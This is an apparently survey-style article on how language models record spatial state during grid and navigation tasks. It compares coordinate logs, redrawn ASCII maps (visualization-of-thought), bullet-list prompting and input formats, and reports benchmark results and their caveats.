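# Spatial scratchpads for navigation and grid tasks in language models

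## Spatial state and the ways a model can write it down

A spatial scratchpad is text or an image that a language model produces during a task to record where things are. A model following directions across a map can answer immediately, or it can first work through the directions and, after every move, write down the player's coordinates or redraw the whole map. These records take time to produce and can contain mistakes, so it isn't obvious that they help. Researchers study them mostly on mazes, box-pushing puzzles and other small grid problems, because a short program can check every intermediate step as well as the answer.

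The *state* of such a task is everything about the grid that can change and matters to the task. In a plain maze this is just the player's cell, since the walls never move. If there are boxes to push, it also includes the position of every box. A *transition* is the change of state that a single move causes under the rules. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, use the textbook notation for a finite automaton, a simple abstract machine with limited memory. It has a finite set of states Q, an alphabet Σ of inputs (here, the moves) and a function δ that takes the current state and one input and returns the next state, so that qᵢ = δ(qᵢ₋₁, σᵢ). *State tracking* means working out the last state from the first one and a given list of moves. *Planning* means choosing a list of moves that reaches a goal.

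Planning more or less includes tracking. *Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) divides planning into a policy, π(a | s), which picks an action a in state s, and a world model, T(s′ | s, a), which predicts the next state s′. Tracking needs only the world model, so a language model can follow any list of moves without error and still be bad at finding a good one. A wrong route through a maze does not by itself show whether the policy or the world model failed.

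A few kinds of task recur in this literature. Written directions come closest to pure tracking. In an example from *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (Yamada, Bao and colleagues, 2023), the player starts at an apple, goes up to a banana, right to an orange, down to a grape and then left, and the model has to name what is there. The path closes a loop, so the answer is the apple. In a maze, the model has to find a route between walls. FrozenLake, a small game from reinforcement-learning research, replaces the walls with holes that end the game. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets and cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In polyomino tiling, the model has to work out how shapes made of joined squares fit into a rectangle. Blocks world has no grid. Its blocks stand in stacks on a table, and only a block with nothing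 on top of it can be moved.

Some benchmarks fall between tracking and planning. *Mind's Eye of LLMs* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2024), which introduced visualization-of-thought prompting, sets two tasks on the same navigation maps. In route planning, the model gives the whole path. In next-step prediction, it receives the first few moves and names only the next one, so it has to track those moves and then make a single choice.

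### One run in three formats

Take a 4×4 grid with cells written as (row, column), counting from 0 at the top left. The player starts at (3,0), the bottom-left corner, and there is a wall at (2,1). A player who walks into a wall or off the edge stays put. The moves are Up, Up, Right, Right, Down, Left. With bare moves, the model writes no state at all before its answer:

```
Up, Up, Right, Right, Down, Left.   Answer: (2,2)
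```

A coordinate log is a written list of positions that the model updates after each move:

```
start   (3,0)
Up      (2,0)
Up      (1,0)
Right   (1,1)
Right   (1,2)
Down    (2,2)
Left    (2,2)   the wall at (2,1) blocks the move
```

A character grid, or ASCII grid, is a map in rows of text symbols. Here `P` is the player, `#` the wall and `.` an open cell. A model would write these drawings one below the other; side by side they are easier to compare:

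```
start   Up      Up      Right   Right   Down    Left
....    ....    ....    ....    ....    ....    ....
....    ....    P...    .P..    ..P.    ....    ....
.#..    P#..    .#..    .#..    .#..    .#P.    .#P.
P...    ....    ....    ....    ....    ....    ....
```

Adding up the moves gives the wrong answer. Two up and one down make a net one up, and two right and one left make a net one right, which puts the player at (2,1), inside the wall. The wall also makes the order of moves matter. From (3,0), Up then Right ends at (2,0), while Right then Up ends at (3,1). Without the wall, both would end at (2,1), and away from the edges a model could just count moves. With obstacles, it has to track the player's current position to work out what the next move does.

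The grid has 15 open cells and therefore 15 states, so with four possible moves, δ is a table of 60 entries. Adding two boxes would raise the number of possible arrangements to 15 × 91 = 1,365. The coordinate log records the player's cell but not the wall, which the model must look up in the original question. The drawing includes the wall but repeats all 16 cells after each move, even though at most two have changed. Planning on this grid is easy, since Right, Right, Up reaches (2,2) in three moves.

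### Why writing the state down can help

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (short chunks of characters), passes it through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is, and outputs one more token. If the model has to name the final cell immediately, it must compute every update along the route within those layers. If it writes (1,1) after the third move, it can start the fourth from (1,1), and the layers only have to handle one move.

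Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) made this argument in *Show Your Work*, which introduced the scratchpad for transformers. They trained models to write out long addition column by column, including carries, on numbers of up to eight digits, then tested them on numbers with nine and ten digits. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on these longer sums, while models with one improved steadily with size. Their work on predicting the output of Python programs is closer to a grid task. The model wrote a *trace*, the full sequence of steps before its answer, which alternated between the line of code just executed and the current value of every variable. A coordinate log has the same layout, with moves in place of code. On simple synthetic programs, the trace raised the accuracy of fine-tuned models from 20% to 41.5%. But a model has to learn to write correct traces, and when the training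 data was only 374 human-written programming tasks, the scratchpad model got 5% right while the model that answered directly got 10%.

Complexity theory makes the argument more exact. Merrill and Sabharwal show that, without intermediate steps, transformers with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with the length of the text can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Simulating finite automata in general is outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it and is conjectured to be larger. With chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning written before the answer, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton in a number of tokens proportional to the input length, using each token as "a kind of recurrent state". A logarithmic number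 of tokens adds little, and a polynomial number yields exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, even with constant precision, T written steps are enough to compute whatever a Boolean circuit of size T can. The intuition is that depth limits how many operations a transformer can perform in sequence, and writing T tokens raises that limit to T. In the paper's experiments on composing permutations, shallow transformers succeeded with chain of thought, while transformers without it needed many layers or failed.

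None of this favors a redrawn map over other ways of recording spatial state. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe how the proofs let a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a machine that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer writes down each step rather than copying out the tape, so its record is much more like a log of changes than a character grid. To find out what a cell of the tape holds, it looks for the most recent step at which the machine was there.

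The theorems also concern what some setting of the weights could do on inputs of any length. They do not establish what training produces, or why a model fails on a short input. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) tested models on short inputs where each event rearranges five items and the model has to give the resulting order. A model with 0.8 billion parameters got 296 of 299 cases right with one event and 2 of 299 with two. A 27-billion-parameter model got 3 of 100 two-event cases right without visible reasoning, and 96 of 100 when it wrote intermediate steps. Combining two rearrangements is surely not too deep a computation for a model of that size, so the limit on depth cannot explain the failures. The models had apparently not learned to do it silently; Lee reports that they typically copied the latest event as if it were the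 new state. But Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that transformers trained on sequences of swaps learn internal mechanisms for composing them.

For long sequences, current models seem to use roughly as much reasoning as the theory suggests. Lee also gave models lists of room swaps among five people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all five documents with 1,000 swaps right, using a median of 27,661 reasoning tokens, compared with 3,092 for 100 swaps. That is about 30 tokens per swap at either length. GPT-6.1 Sol also solved all five, and its use grew more slowly, from 2,389 tokens for 100 swaps to 15,534 for 1,000. The kind of update also matters. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI handle variables well when each update overwrites the old value.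 They lose accuracy over long sequences when the new value depends on the old one, as in x = x + 5, or when variables swap values. A step on a grid depends on the old value, because the new column is the old column plus one.

### From a grid to a string of tokens

A text-only transformer receives a grid as one long string, row after row, with a newline symbol at the end of each row. If W is the width and counting starts at 0, the cell (r, c) is at position r(W + 1) + c. In the 4×4 example, the wall is at position 11 and the player starts at position 15. The neighbour to the right is always one symbol later, while the neighbour below is W + 1 symbols later, which is 5 in this example and 11 on a map ten cells wide. A model trained on only one map size may well not have learned that the shift for Down depends on the width.

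Other orderings also change how far apart neighbouring cells are in the list. Besides listing objects row by row, Yamada and colleagues tried a snake order, which runs along one row and back along the next. On a 3×3 map, a cell in the first row and the cell directly below it are then one place apart in the list at the end where the order turns, and five places apart at the other end.

All of this assumes that each symbol is one token. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens for the model, tends to merge characters that often occur together. Suppose it turns a row of four dots into a single token, splits `.#..` into `.`, `#` and `..`, and splits `P...` into `P` and `...`, with each newline as its own token. Successive steps down column 1 of the starting map are then two, three and four tokens long, instead of always W + 1. Several cells also now share a token, so the model must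 know from training how many characters the token contains and in what order. *ASCIIEval* (2024), a benchmark of pictures made from text characters, proposes this loss of vertical alignment as the likely bottleneck in recognising them.

One way to keep symbols in separate tokens is to put spaces between them, as Nye and colleagues did with digits, but the results on maps are mixed. Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Stuck in the Matrix*, looked at how OpenAI's tokenizers split grids of dots. With spaces, every dot forms a token together with its space. Without them, up to 32 dots can merge into one token, and shorter runs often break in two at irregular points. Removing the spaces improved accuracy when GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to say which quarter of a grid contained an X, but it made accuracy fall faster with grid size when they had to find the cells of a hidden word.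 Bai and colleagues suggest that long runs of dots leave less to count and make the X stand out, whereas letters without spaces merge into arbitrary fragments. If they are right, merging mainly hurts tasks that need exact cells, such as tracking a player next to a wall.

### Writing, reading back and applying a move

A scratchpad in any format is useful only if the model can write the state, read it back, and apply a move to it, and each of these steps can fail while the others work.

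Reading is the easiest to isolate, because one can give the model a finished map and ask about it. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) did this with questions such as which object occupies a given cell, where an object is and what surrounds it, with no moves involved. On Sokoban maps, GPT-4 answered 48% correctly using 44 tokens on average, and GPT-5 answered 98% correctly using 891. According to Hou and colleagues, reasoning models overcome merged tokens by spelling them out character by character, in effect writing a second scratchpad to read the first. Reading back one's own record is harder still, because old versions stay in the text. After six redrawn grids, the text contains seven copies of `P`, including the one in the starting grid, and only the last is current.

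A model that reads text layouts well may not write them well. In the same benchmark, GPT-5 produced exactly aligned tables in only 36% of cases. Tables are harder to lay out than a map with one character per cell, because their entries vary in length and need padding, but 36% is still far below 98%.

A scratchpad does not by itself prevent errors in applying moves. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that scratchpads preserve the state but do not check whether the transitions between states are valid. In Lee's room-swap task, four models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, solved none of the five 1,000-swap documents by reasoning alone. They extracted every swap correctly when asked only to list them, and solved all five documents when an ordinary program combined the swaps.

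The three failures have different effects on the 4×4 grid. A model that applies the last move wrongly walks left into (2,1) and draws the row as `.P..`, which erases the wall from this drawing and any later ones copied from it. A model that reads back the wrong drawing, for example the one before Down, moves left from (1,2) and answers (1,1). A model that writes the fifth state one column too far right, as `.#.P`, moves left from (2,3) without meeting a wall and answers (2,2), which is correct despite the mistake.

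## Visualization-of-thought: redrawing the grid after each step

Wu and colleagues got GPT-4 to redraw the map by ending each question with the sentence "Visualize the state after each reasoning step." They gave it no worked examples and no drawing tool. The model alternated between writing a step in words and drawing a small map in text until it answered. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the scores are dated, but later researchers still use the prompt. Wu and colleagues also examined the drawings as well as the answers, so we can ask whether the drawings caused the improvement.

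### What the prompt changes

In ordinary chain of thought, a model with parameters θ reads a question x and writes steps z₁, z₂ and so on. It samples each step given the question and the steps before it, and finally samples the answer. VoT adds a drawing vᵢ after each step zᵢ:

```
vᵢ    ~  p_θ( vᵢ    | prompt, x, z₁…zᵢ, v₁…vᵢ₋₁ )
zᵢ₊₁  ~  p_θ( zᵢ₊₁  | prompt, x, z₁…zᵢ, v₁…vᵢ )
```

The sign ~ means "sampled from", and everything after the bar is text already in the model's context. In the first line, the model draws a map based on the question, all the steps so far and all the earlier drawings. In the second, it writes the next step based on the same text plus the new drawing.

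Both lines contain the same p_θ, so the model that might misapply a move also draws the result, and nothing outside the model checks the drawing. The drawing therefore adds no information that the model could not, in principle, have worked out from the earlier text. If it helps, it must do so by spreading the work over more tokens or by putting the current state where the model can easily read it back. The drawing also has to come before the answer, since a token can influence only later tokens.

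One of GPT-4's answers shows what this looks like in practice. The question described a 3×3 map with an object in each cell. GPT-4 shortened each object to a letter and put asterisks around the current one. After five moves it had drawn this:

```
| S | B | M |
|*P*| C | V |
| T | W | C |
```

The player is at P, a pot pie. The C in the bottom row is a conch and the C in the middle row is a confectionery store, so a reader cannot tell them apart from the drawing alone. Before each drawing, GPT-4 wrote a sentence naming the object, and the drawing showed its position. Two moves later, the asterisks had reached B, a black-and-white colobus, which was the right answer.

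GPT-4's format varied. In the navigation tasks, Wu and colleagues counted nearly 30 different symbols for recording progress. Some drawings marked only the current cell, while others used arrows for the direction of travel or numbers for the order of the moves. In some, GPT-4 marked the road behind it as obstacles to avoid going back. A map that marks only the current cell leaves out the route so far, which numbered cells preserve.

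### The tasks and the four conditions

Wu and colleagues generated 200 maps, each 3×3, for the written directions. For navigation, they generated 496 maps of up to 7×9 cells from emoji squares, with a house at the start and an office at the destination. Each navigation map has exactly one route. In each move, the model chooses a direction and follows the road to its end, so one move can cross several cells. The routes take two to seven moves, and half of the maps need seven. Wu and colleagues also used these maps to create 2,520 next-step questions. The 796 tiling questions use a 5×4 rectangle filled with five pieces of four squares each. Wu and colleagues removed two or three pieces and gave two variants of each removed piece, and the model had to say which variant of a given piece fits.

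The roads alternate between horizontal and vertical, so the next move is always at a right angle to the last one. A solver that used only this fact and guessed between the two remaining directions would get 50% of the next-step questions right. Choosing between the two variants at random would also give 50% in tiling.

The first of the four conditions was ordinary chain of thought, prompted with "Let's think step by step." The second put "Don't use visualization" before that sentence. The third used the ordinary chain-of-thought prompt but also gave a picture of the map to GPT-4 Vision, the version of the model that accepts images. The fourth was VoT. In every condition the model ran at temperature 0, so it always took the most probable next token. No condition controlled for answer length, though redrawing a 7×9 map after each of seven moves means writing 441 squares.

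| Condition | Route planning | Next step | Tiling | Written directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 9.5% | 48.6% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Chain of thought, drawing forbidden | 10.3% | 48.5% | 47.0% | 35.5% |
| Chain of thought, map as an image | 5.6% | 46.6% | 49.6% | – |
| Visualization-of-thought | 14.7% | 55.3% | 63.9% | 59.0% |

VoT scored highest on all four tasks. Its lead over ordinary chain of thought was statistically significant on every task except written directions, where VoT got 118 of 200 answers right and chain of thought got 108. Wu and colleagues report p < 0.16 for that difference, which matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.31.

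The significant gains are still modest. In route planning, GPT-4 went from solving 47 of the 496 maps to 73, under fairly lenient scoring. The scoring program skipped any move that broke the rules, so a route could run into obstacles and still count as a success. In next-step prediction, ordinary chain of thought scored slightly below the coin toss, and VoT scored about five points above it.

VoT's effect on next-step scores also varies with the length of the route. It did not improve GPT-4's score on maps with two or three moves, although there were only 40 such questions. It added 8 points on maps with four moves, 13 with five, 3 with six and 7 with seven. With Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the gain was about 2 points or less up to five moves, and about 6 points at six and seven. This roughly fits the idea that a written state is more useful when there is more to keep track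 of, but the gain does not grow steadily.

### How often GPT-4 drew anything

The comparison in the table is less clean than it looks, because GPT-4 often drew maps without being told to. *Visualization-of-Thought Elicits* (2024), the first version of the paper, reports how many answers contained at least one drawing before the final answer:

| Condition | Route planning | Next step | Tiling | Written directions |
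|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing forbidden | 0% | 5.5% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 1.8% | 91.0% | 59.2% | 30.5% |
| Visualization-of-thought | 99.2% | 95.3% | 87.4% | 80.5% |

Route planning is the only task with a real comparison between drawing and not drawing, because the model almost never drew a map with ordinary chain of thought and almost always drew one with VoT. The rise from 9.5% to 14.7% on this task is therefore the paper's best evidence that the VoT prompt helps by making the model draw.

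Next-step prediction is harder to explain this way. When Wu and colleagues forbade drawing, GPT-4 drew in 5.5% of its answers and got 48.5% right. With ordinary chain of thought, it drew in 91% and got 48.6% right. The extra maps don't seem to have helped, possibly because many of the sequences were incomplete. Only 59% of the chain-of-thought answers had one drawing for every step, compared with 93% under VoT, and a single map at the start doesn't track the later moves. But the VoT sentence may also have changed something else, such as how carefully GPT-4 worked through the moves.

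In tiling, accuracy rises with the amount of drawing, from 47% to 54% to 64%. On written directions, most of the difference is between forbidding drawings and allowing them. GPT-4 got 54% right with ordinary chain of thought, even though 69.5% of those answers contained no drawing, and an explicit ban on drawing cut its score to 35.5%. Even if all the answers with a drawing (30.5%) had been correct, the rest would still account for 23.5 of the 54 points, so the model could sometimes follow directions without a map. The ban may also have discouraged more than drawings, for instance by making the model write shorter steps.

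### Small changes in wording

How much GPT-4 drew depended on the exact wording of the prompt. Wu and colleagues removed the word "reasoning" from the VoT prompt, leaving an instruction to visualize the state after each step. In many route-planning cases, GPT-4 then gave the whole route first and drew the maps afterwards, and both the tracking rate and the accuracy fell. An answer can therefore contain a full set of maps that played no part in choosing the route.

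On written directions, GPT-4 drew a complete sequence of drawings in 20% of its answers when given the standard prompt. Telling it to "use ascii-art to visualize" raised this to 98.5%, but accuracy rose only from 59% to 62.5%, or seven more correct answers out of 200. This small gain suggests that missing drawings were not the main reason for GPT-4's errors.

Wu and colleagues suspect that the ability to draw comes partly from source code, where programmers illustrate data structures in comments. The code for a double-ended queue in Rust, for example, shows a diagram, an operation and then the updated diagram, much as VoT does. They did not test this conjecture by changing the training data.

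### Most of the drawings were wrong

Wu and colleagues checked the last drawing in each VoT answer for navigation and tiling. The drawing followed the task's rules, such as not overlapping pieces or crossing obstacles, in 51% of navigation answers and 52% of tiling answers. It matched the true state in only 26.5% and 24.3%, respectively. When it did match, GPT-4 answered correctly in 65% of navigation cases and 77% of tiling cases.

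The paper does not report how often GPT-4 was right when its drawing was wrong, and its figures do not allow an exact calculation. It does not give the number of answers behind the figures or specify which task the navigation figures cover. The navigation figures cannot cover all the route-planning answers, because 26.5% × 65% would imply a success rate of at least 17%, above the actual 14.7%. The next-step score also rose from 54.7% in the first version of the paper to 55.3% in the final one, while the figures for the drawings stayed the same, so the score and the drawing figures may not describe the same set of answers.

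If the tiling drawings came from the 796 scored answers, at most about 18.7% of those answers (24.3% × 77.2%) were correct and had an accurate final drawing. This limit assumes that every answer had a drawing. GPT-4 got 63.9% right, so at least 45% of all answers were correct with a final drawing that was wrong or missing. The accuracy of answers without an accurate final drawing was about 60%, whether all the answers had a drawing or only the 87% in the table above, compared with 54% for ordinary chain of thought. Accurate final maps therefore cannot be the whole reason for the gain, unless GPT-4 happened to draw accurately on the harder puzzles.

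The gap between 77% and 60% could arise because good drawings lead to good answers, or because some puzzles are easier both to draw and to answer. A map can also contain errors that don't matter, because the model needs only the squares around the current corner to choose the next direction.

The printed examples include errors both in the drawings and in the reasoning from them. In one tiling answer, GPT-4 said it was placing a certain variant of the L-shaped piece but drew something else, and later chose the wrong variant of the straight piece even though its map was valid. In another, it ruled out both variants of a piece, one of them because of an overlap that did not exist. Because this contradicted the question, which guaranteed a solution, GPT-4 went back, tried the top-left corner and found the solution. Wu and colleagues present this as visualization helping the model to correct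 itself, but GPT-4 had not noticed the error from the drawings alone.

### Where redrawing did not help

Wu and colleagues also tested VoT on a task where they expected it to be useless, moving around a ring of 12 places. With no walls and only two directions, a model can add up the moves, as on an open grid. Fifteen steps clockwise and three counter-clockwise lead back to the starting point, since (15 − 3) mod 12 = 0. Ordinary chain of thought got 52.5% right and VoT 49.5%. The difference, six questions out of 200, is too small to prove that drawing did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

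Weaker models gained little from VoT. With Llama 3 8B, it slightly lowered accuracy on next-step prediction (28.7% to 26.8%), tiling and written directions, and in route planning it solved one map where chain of thought had solved none. VoT raised GPT-3.5's accuracy in tiling from 44.1% to 48.0% but lowered it on next-step prediction from 17.4% to 13.1%, where random guessing among four directions would score 25%. In route planning, GPT-3.5 with ordinary chain of thought often listed random moves until it ran out of output tokens. VoT made this less common but didn't produce more successful routes. Llama 3 70B behaved more like GPT-4, improving from 2.6% to 5.8% in route planning and from 49.0% to 54.1% on next-step prediction, though it gained nothing in tiling. VoT apparently helps only models that can already draw and read maps reasonably well.

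### Adding a bullet list and coordinates

In *The Power of Bullet Lists*, Cho, Park and Hockenmaier (2025) extended the prompt into Patient-VoT, which adds two instructions. The model must first convert the map information into a detailed bullet list. It must then solve the problem twice, recording the state as coordinates the first time and as drawings the second, and use the second attempt to fix any errors in the first.

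Cho and colleagues also partly re-tested plain VoT on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They rebuilt the datasets from the published descriptions, with 200 written-direction problems, 408 route-planning maps and 200 tiling puzzles. They made the written-direction problems harder by counting an answer only if it correctly listed all eight objects along the way, whereas Wu and colleagues had checked only the last one. Scores therefore can't be compared between the two papers, but the differences between prompts within each paper can.

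On written directions, plain VoT clearly beat chain of thought for three of the models. GPT-4o rose from 8.5% to 26.2%, GPT-4o-mini from 2.7% to 22.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 37.7% to 50.7%. GPT-4-turbo gained 4 points, and Claude 3 Haiku solved nothing with either prompt. The route-planning result did not replicate. GPT-4o fell from 7.3% to 5.2%, and GPT-4-turbo, a close relative of the model Wu and colleagues used, fell from 5.6% to 3.4%. The other three models' scores changed by less than a point. The two drops amount to about nine maps each, and GPT-4o's chain-of-thought score varied a lot between runs, so they are weak evidence that VoT hurts performance. But they weaken the comparison that had most cleanly supported drawing. In tiling, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained much, from 15.2% to 22.3%.

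With the full Patient-VoT prompt, all five models improved on all three tasks. GPT-4o reached 83.8% on written directions and 30.2% in route planning. Its ablations, in which Cho and colleagues removed parts of the prompt, suggest that most of this had little to do with drawing:

| What GPT-4o wrote | Written directions | Route planning | Tiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings only (plain VoT) | 26.2% | 5.2% | 29.0% |
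| Coordinates, then drawings | 31.3% | 12.2% | 34.3% |
| Bullet list, then drawings | 48.8% | 21.7% | 34.9% |
| Bullet list, then coordinates | 80.5% | 26.1% | 35.3% |
| Bullet list, coordinates, then drawings | 83.8% | 30.2% | 36.3% |

Once the model had written the bullet list, it scored 80.5% on written directions with coordinates and 48.8% with drawings. Adding drawings to the coordinates raised scores by 3 points on written directions, 4 on route planning and 1 on tiling. This gain might reflect a synergy between the two formats, as Cho and colleagues say, but the full prompt also gives the model a second attempt, which could catch a few mistakes in any format.

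However, the second attempt does not explain why coordinates worked so well. A separate test on written directions compared three versions of the prompt, and the model solved each problem twice in all of them. The full prompt scored 61%. The score fell to 39% when compass directions replaced the coordinates in the first attempt, and to 36% when the prompt did not specify a format for that attempt.

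The bullet list seems to help mainly by getting the starting map right. In written directions, the question describes the map in a long sentence, which the model has to turn into a grid before it can track anything. GPT-4o drew the starting grid wrongly in 52% of cases with plain VoT and in 8% after writing a bullet list. *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) also found, more generally, that models interpret finished layouts well but struggle to build them from text.

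Cho and colleagues checked 100 GPT-4o-mini answers under each prompt. With plain VoT, the model got the starting grid right in 35 cases, and 21 of those led to a correct final answer. With Patient-VoT, it got the grid right in 87 cases, and 61 of those led to a correct final answer. Most of the gain came from getting the starting grid right more often, since the success rate after a correct start rose only from 60% to 70%. At 60%, the 52 additional correct grids would still have produced about 31 of the 40 additional correct answers. Coordinates also introduced a new error. In 11 of the 100 answers, GPT-4o-mini used one system of axes to read the map and another to follow the moves.

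The bullet list does more than help convert words to a grid. It also raised GPT-4o's route-planning score from 5.2% to 21.7%, even though the question in that task already contains a finished map. On calendar scheduling, which involves no map, adding the list to ordinary chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score from 48.4% to 60.4%. Cho and colleagues suggest that lists help because they are common in training data and simple to process. Part of Patient-VoT's apparent improvement in spatial reasoning probably comes from better reading of the question.

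Like the original VoT sentence, the method is sensitive to wording. Cho and colleagues replaced the bullet list with other formats and tested three differently worded prompts for each. On written directions, GPT-4o scored 83% with the bullet list, 33% to 40.5% with tables, 30.5% to 60% with HTML and 25% to 62.5% with JSON, a format for structured data. The two best HTML prompts were the ones that told the model to use HTML's list tags. The spread within JSON is larger than most of the differences between VoT and chain of thought in either paper, which is a good reason for caution about results from a single prompt.

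In the same test, drawing may have hurt GPT-4o-mini when it was given a bullet list. Without the list, the model scored 3% with chain of thought and 22% with VoT. With the list, it scored 44.5% with chain of thought and 37.5% with VoT. GPT-4o did better with VoT, scoring 53% against 34.5% with chain of thought. GPT-4o-mini's drop amounts to only 14 of 200 questions, so it could be chance. But it is also plausible that drawing helps a weak model that has no other organized record of the map, and that once the model has one, drawing errors outweigh the benefit.

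### Reasoning models

No published work appears to repeat the comparison between VoT and chain of thought on grid tasks with a reasoning model, meaning a model trained to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. *MazeEval* (2025) recommends VoT as a promising direction for mazes but does not report testing it. *OMIBench* (2026) uses the VoT sentence word for word with newer models that accept images, but its questions are olympiad problems with several pictures each. *Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought*, the method in *Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (2025), generates images instead of text maps.

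The nearest evidence comes from *PetriBench* (2026), which tests how well models reason about systems whose state changes. It compares GPT-5.6 Sol with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. The prompt made no significant overall difference, whether the model's internal reasoning was set to medium effort or switched off. Switching off internal reasoning had a much larger effect, with accuracy falling sharply toward the benchmark's baseline. The model then sometimes wrote visible working at least as long as its usual reasoning, without a matching gain in accuracy. None of these prompts told the model to draw, so the result does not settle what VoT would do, but it makes it doubtful that one added sentence would change much in a model that already reasons at length.

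Recent models may also draw maps without being asked to. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that every model it tested on pictures of mazes first converted the picture into a text grid and then traced paths through it step by step. The models drew this grid at the start and did not necessarily redraw it after every move. Even so, ordinary chain of thought is no longer a condition without drawings, if it ever was, so a repeat of the experiment would have to count the maps in both conditions.

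## Coordinate logs compared with character grids

GPT-4o did much better on Cho and colleagues' written directions when it recorded positions as coordinates than when it drew maps. That experiment varied the *trace format*, which is what the model writes while it reasons. Most other evidence for coordinates comes from varying the *input format*, which is how the question presents the map. A model can read a character grid and reason in coordinates, so results about one format may not carry over to the other. Input results still matter for scratchpads because a model has to read back what it writes, but they don't show how reliably it can write in each format.

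### How the question presents the map

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave four models the same mazes in two formats. An adjacency list names every pair of neighbouring cells with an open passage between them, such as `(0,0) <--> (0,1)`. The other format was a character grid. There were 50 mazes of each size, with the start and goal in opposite corners. These are the scores with a chain-of-thought prompt, which told the model to analyse the maze, compare routes and check its path for wall crossings:

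| Model | 5×5 list | 5×5 grid | 7×7 list | 7×7 grid | 9×9 list | 9×9 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 34% | 80% | 16% | 42% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 26% | 60% | 8% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 40% | 14% | 24% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% | 24% | 16% | 8% | 12% |

On the three smaller maze sizes, Gemini scored 78–86% with lists and 16–34% with grids, including 78% and 28% on 6×6 mazes. Two other models show a similar gap, but GPT-5-mini did not consistently score higher with either format. Three of the four are their makers' smaller models, and newer versions have since replaced all four.

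Without the chain-of-thought prompt, Gemini did better with grids instead, solving 34% of 5×5 mazes from grids and only 8% from lists. Adding the prompt raised the list score to 86% and left the grid score at 34%, so the list seems to be easier to work through in writing, not simply easier to read. When Li and colleagues asked about distances in mazes given as lists, Gemini wrote out breadth-first searches, which visit all the cells one step from the start, then all those two steps away, and so on. An adjacency list suits this procedure because each entry is a step the search can take. With a character grid, the model first has to work out each cell's exits from the symbols around it.

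This also means the experiment tests more than coordinates. The list shows which cells connect and puts walls between cells, whereas the grid gives each wall its own cell, which normally makes the maze about twice as wide. The two inputs therefore differ in size as well as notation.

Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, used a plainer coordinate format that lists the open cells without saying which ones connect. The model has to notice for itself that (2,1) and (2,2) are neighbours. They compared this with a description in words, a character grid and a picture, on 150 mazes that were three, five or seven open cells wide:

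| Map given as | Mean | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 34% | 70% | 15% | 17% |
| Words | 27% | 53% | 9% | 18% |
| Character grid | 15% | 30% | 14% | 2% |
| Picture | 7% | 5% | 0% | 17% |

Coordinates have the highest mean score, but DeepSeek-V3 accounts for much of the lead. GPT-4o's scores for coordinates and grids differ by about one maze, and Llama 3.3 70B did as well with words as with coordinates. Jiang and colleagues therefore claim only that the ordering holds on average. Llama is a text-only model, so its 17% score on pictures is hard to interpret. All three models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones.

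In both papers, models had to give the route as a list of coordinates. A model given coordinates can answer in the same notation, while a model given a character grid has to convert every cell on its route by counting rows and columns. Some of the gap may therefore come from writing the answer rather than reading the map.

*From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) avoids this problem by asking for one direction at a time. A program applied each move and gave the model its new position, so the model didn't have to keep track of it. The grid was 5×5 with no obstacles, and the models were versions of Llama 3 with 1 to 90 billion parameters, all of them now small or superseded. Coordinates still did best, most clearly in the middle of that range. The 8-billion-parameter model reached the goal in 66% of trials with coordinates in JSON and in 30% with a grid of symbols. The largest model reached it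 in 98% with JSON. But without obstacles, the task only requires comparing two pairs of numbers. If the goal's column number is higher than the player's, for example, moving right is correct. This is close to the best case for coordinates, so the result is weak evidence about maps with walls.

Martorell also used the 8-billion-parameter model's activations to predict where the player and the goal were. The predictions were best at around layer 5 when the question used coordinates or prose, and at around layer 10 when it used a character grid. This fits the idea that converting a position in a string into a position on a map takes extra computation. Across all six input formats, 448 units in the network correlated with the player's horizontal position and 258 with its vertical position, but none correlated with one particular cell. So the model's format-independent representation of position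 looks more like a pair of coordinates than a map. The model may not rely on these units, though, since silencing them left the success rate at 62%, compared with 59% for the intact model.

### When the answer is itself a coordinate log

Jiang and colleagues found that coordinates worked best on average, so they used them for mazes up to 30×30. DeepSeek-V3's success rate still fell from 96% at 3×3 to 6% at 10×10, and all three models scored at or near zero by 15×15. The models could still read the maps, since they listed the open cells in a given row correctly 92–100% of the time at every size.

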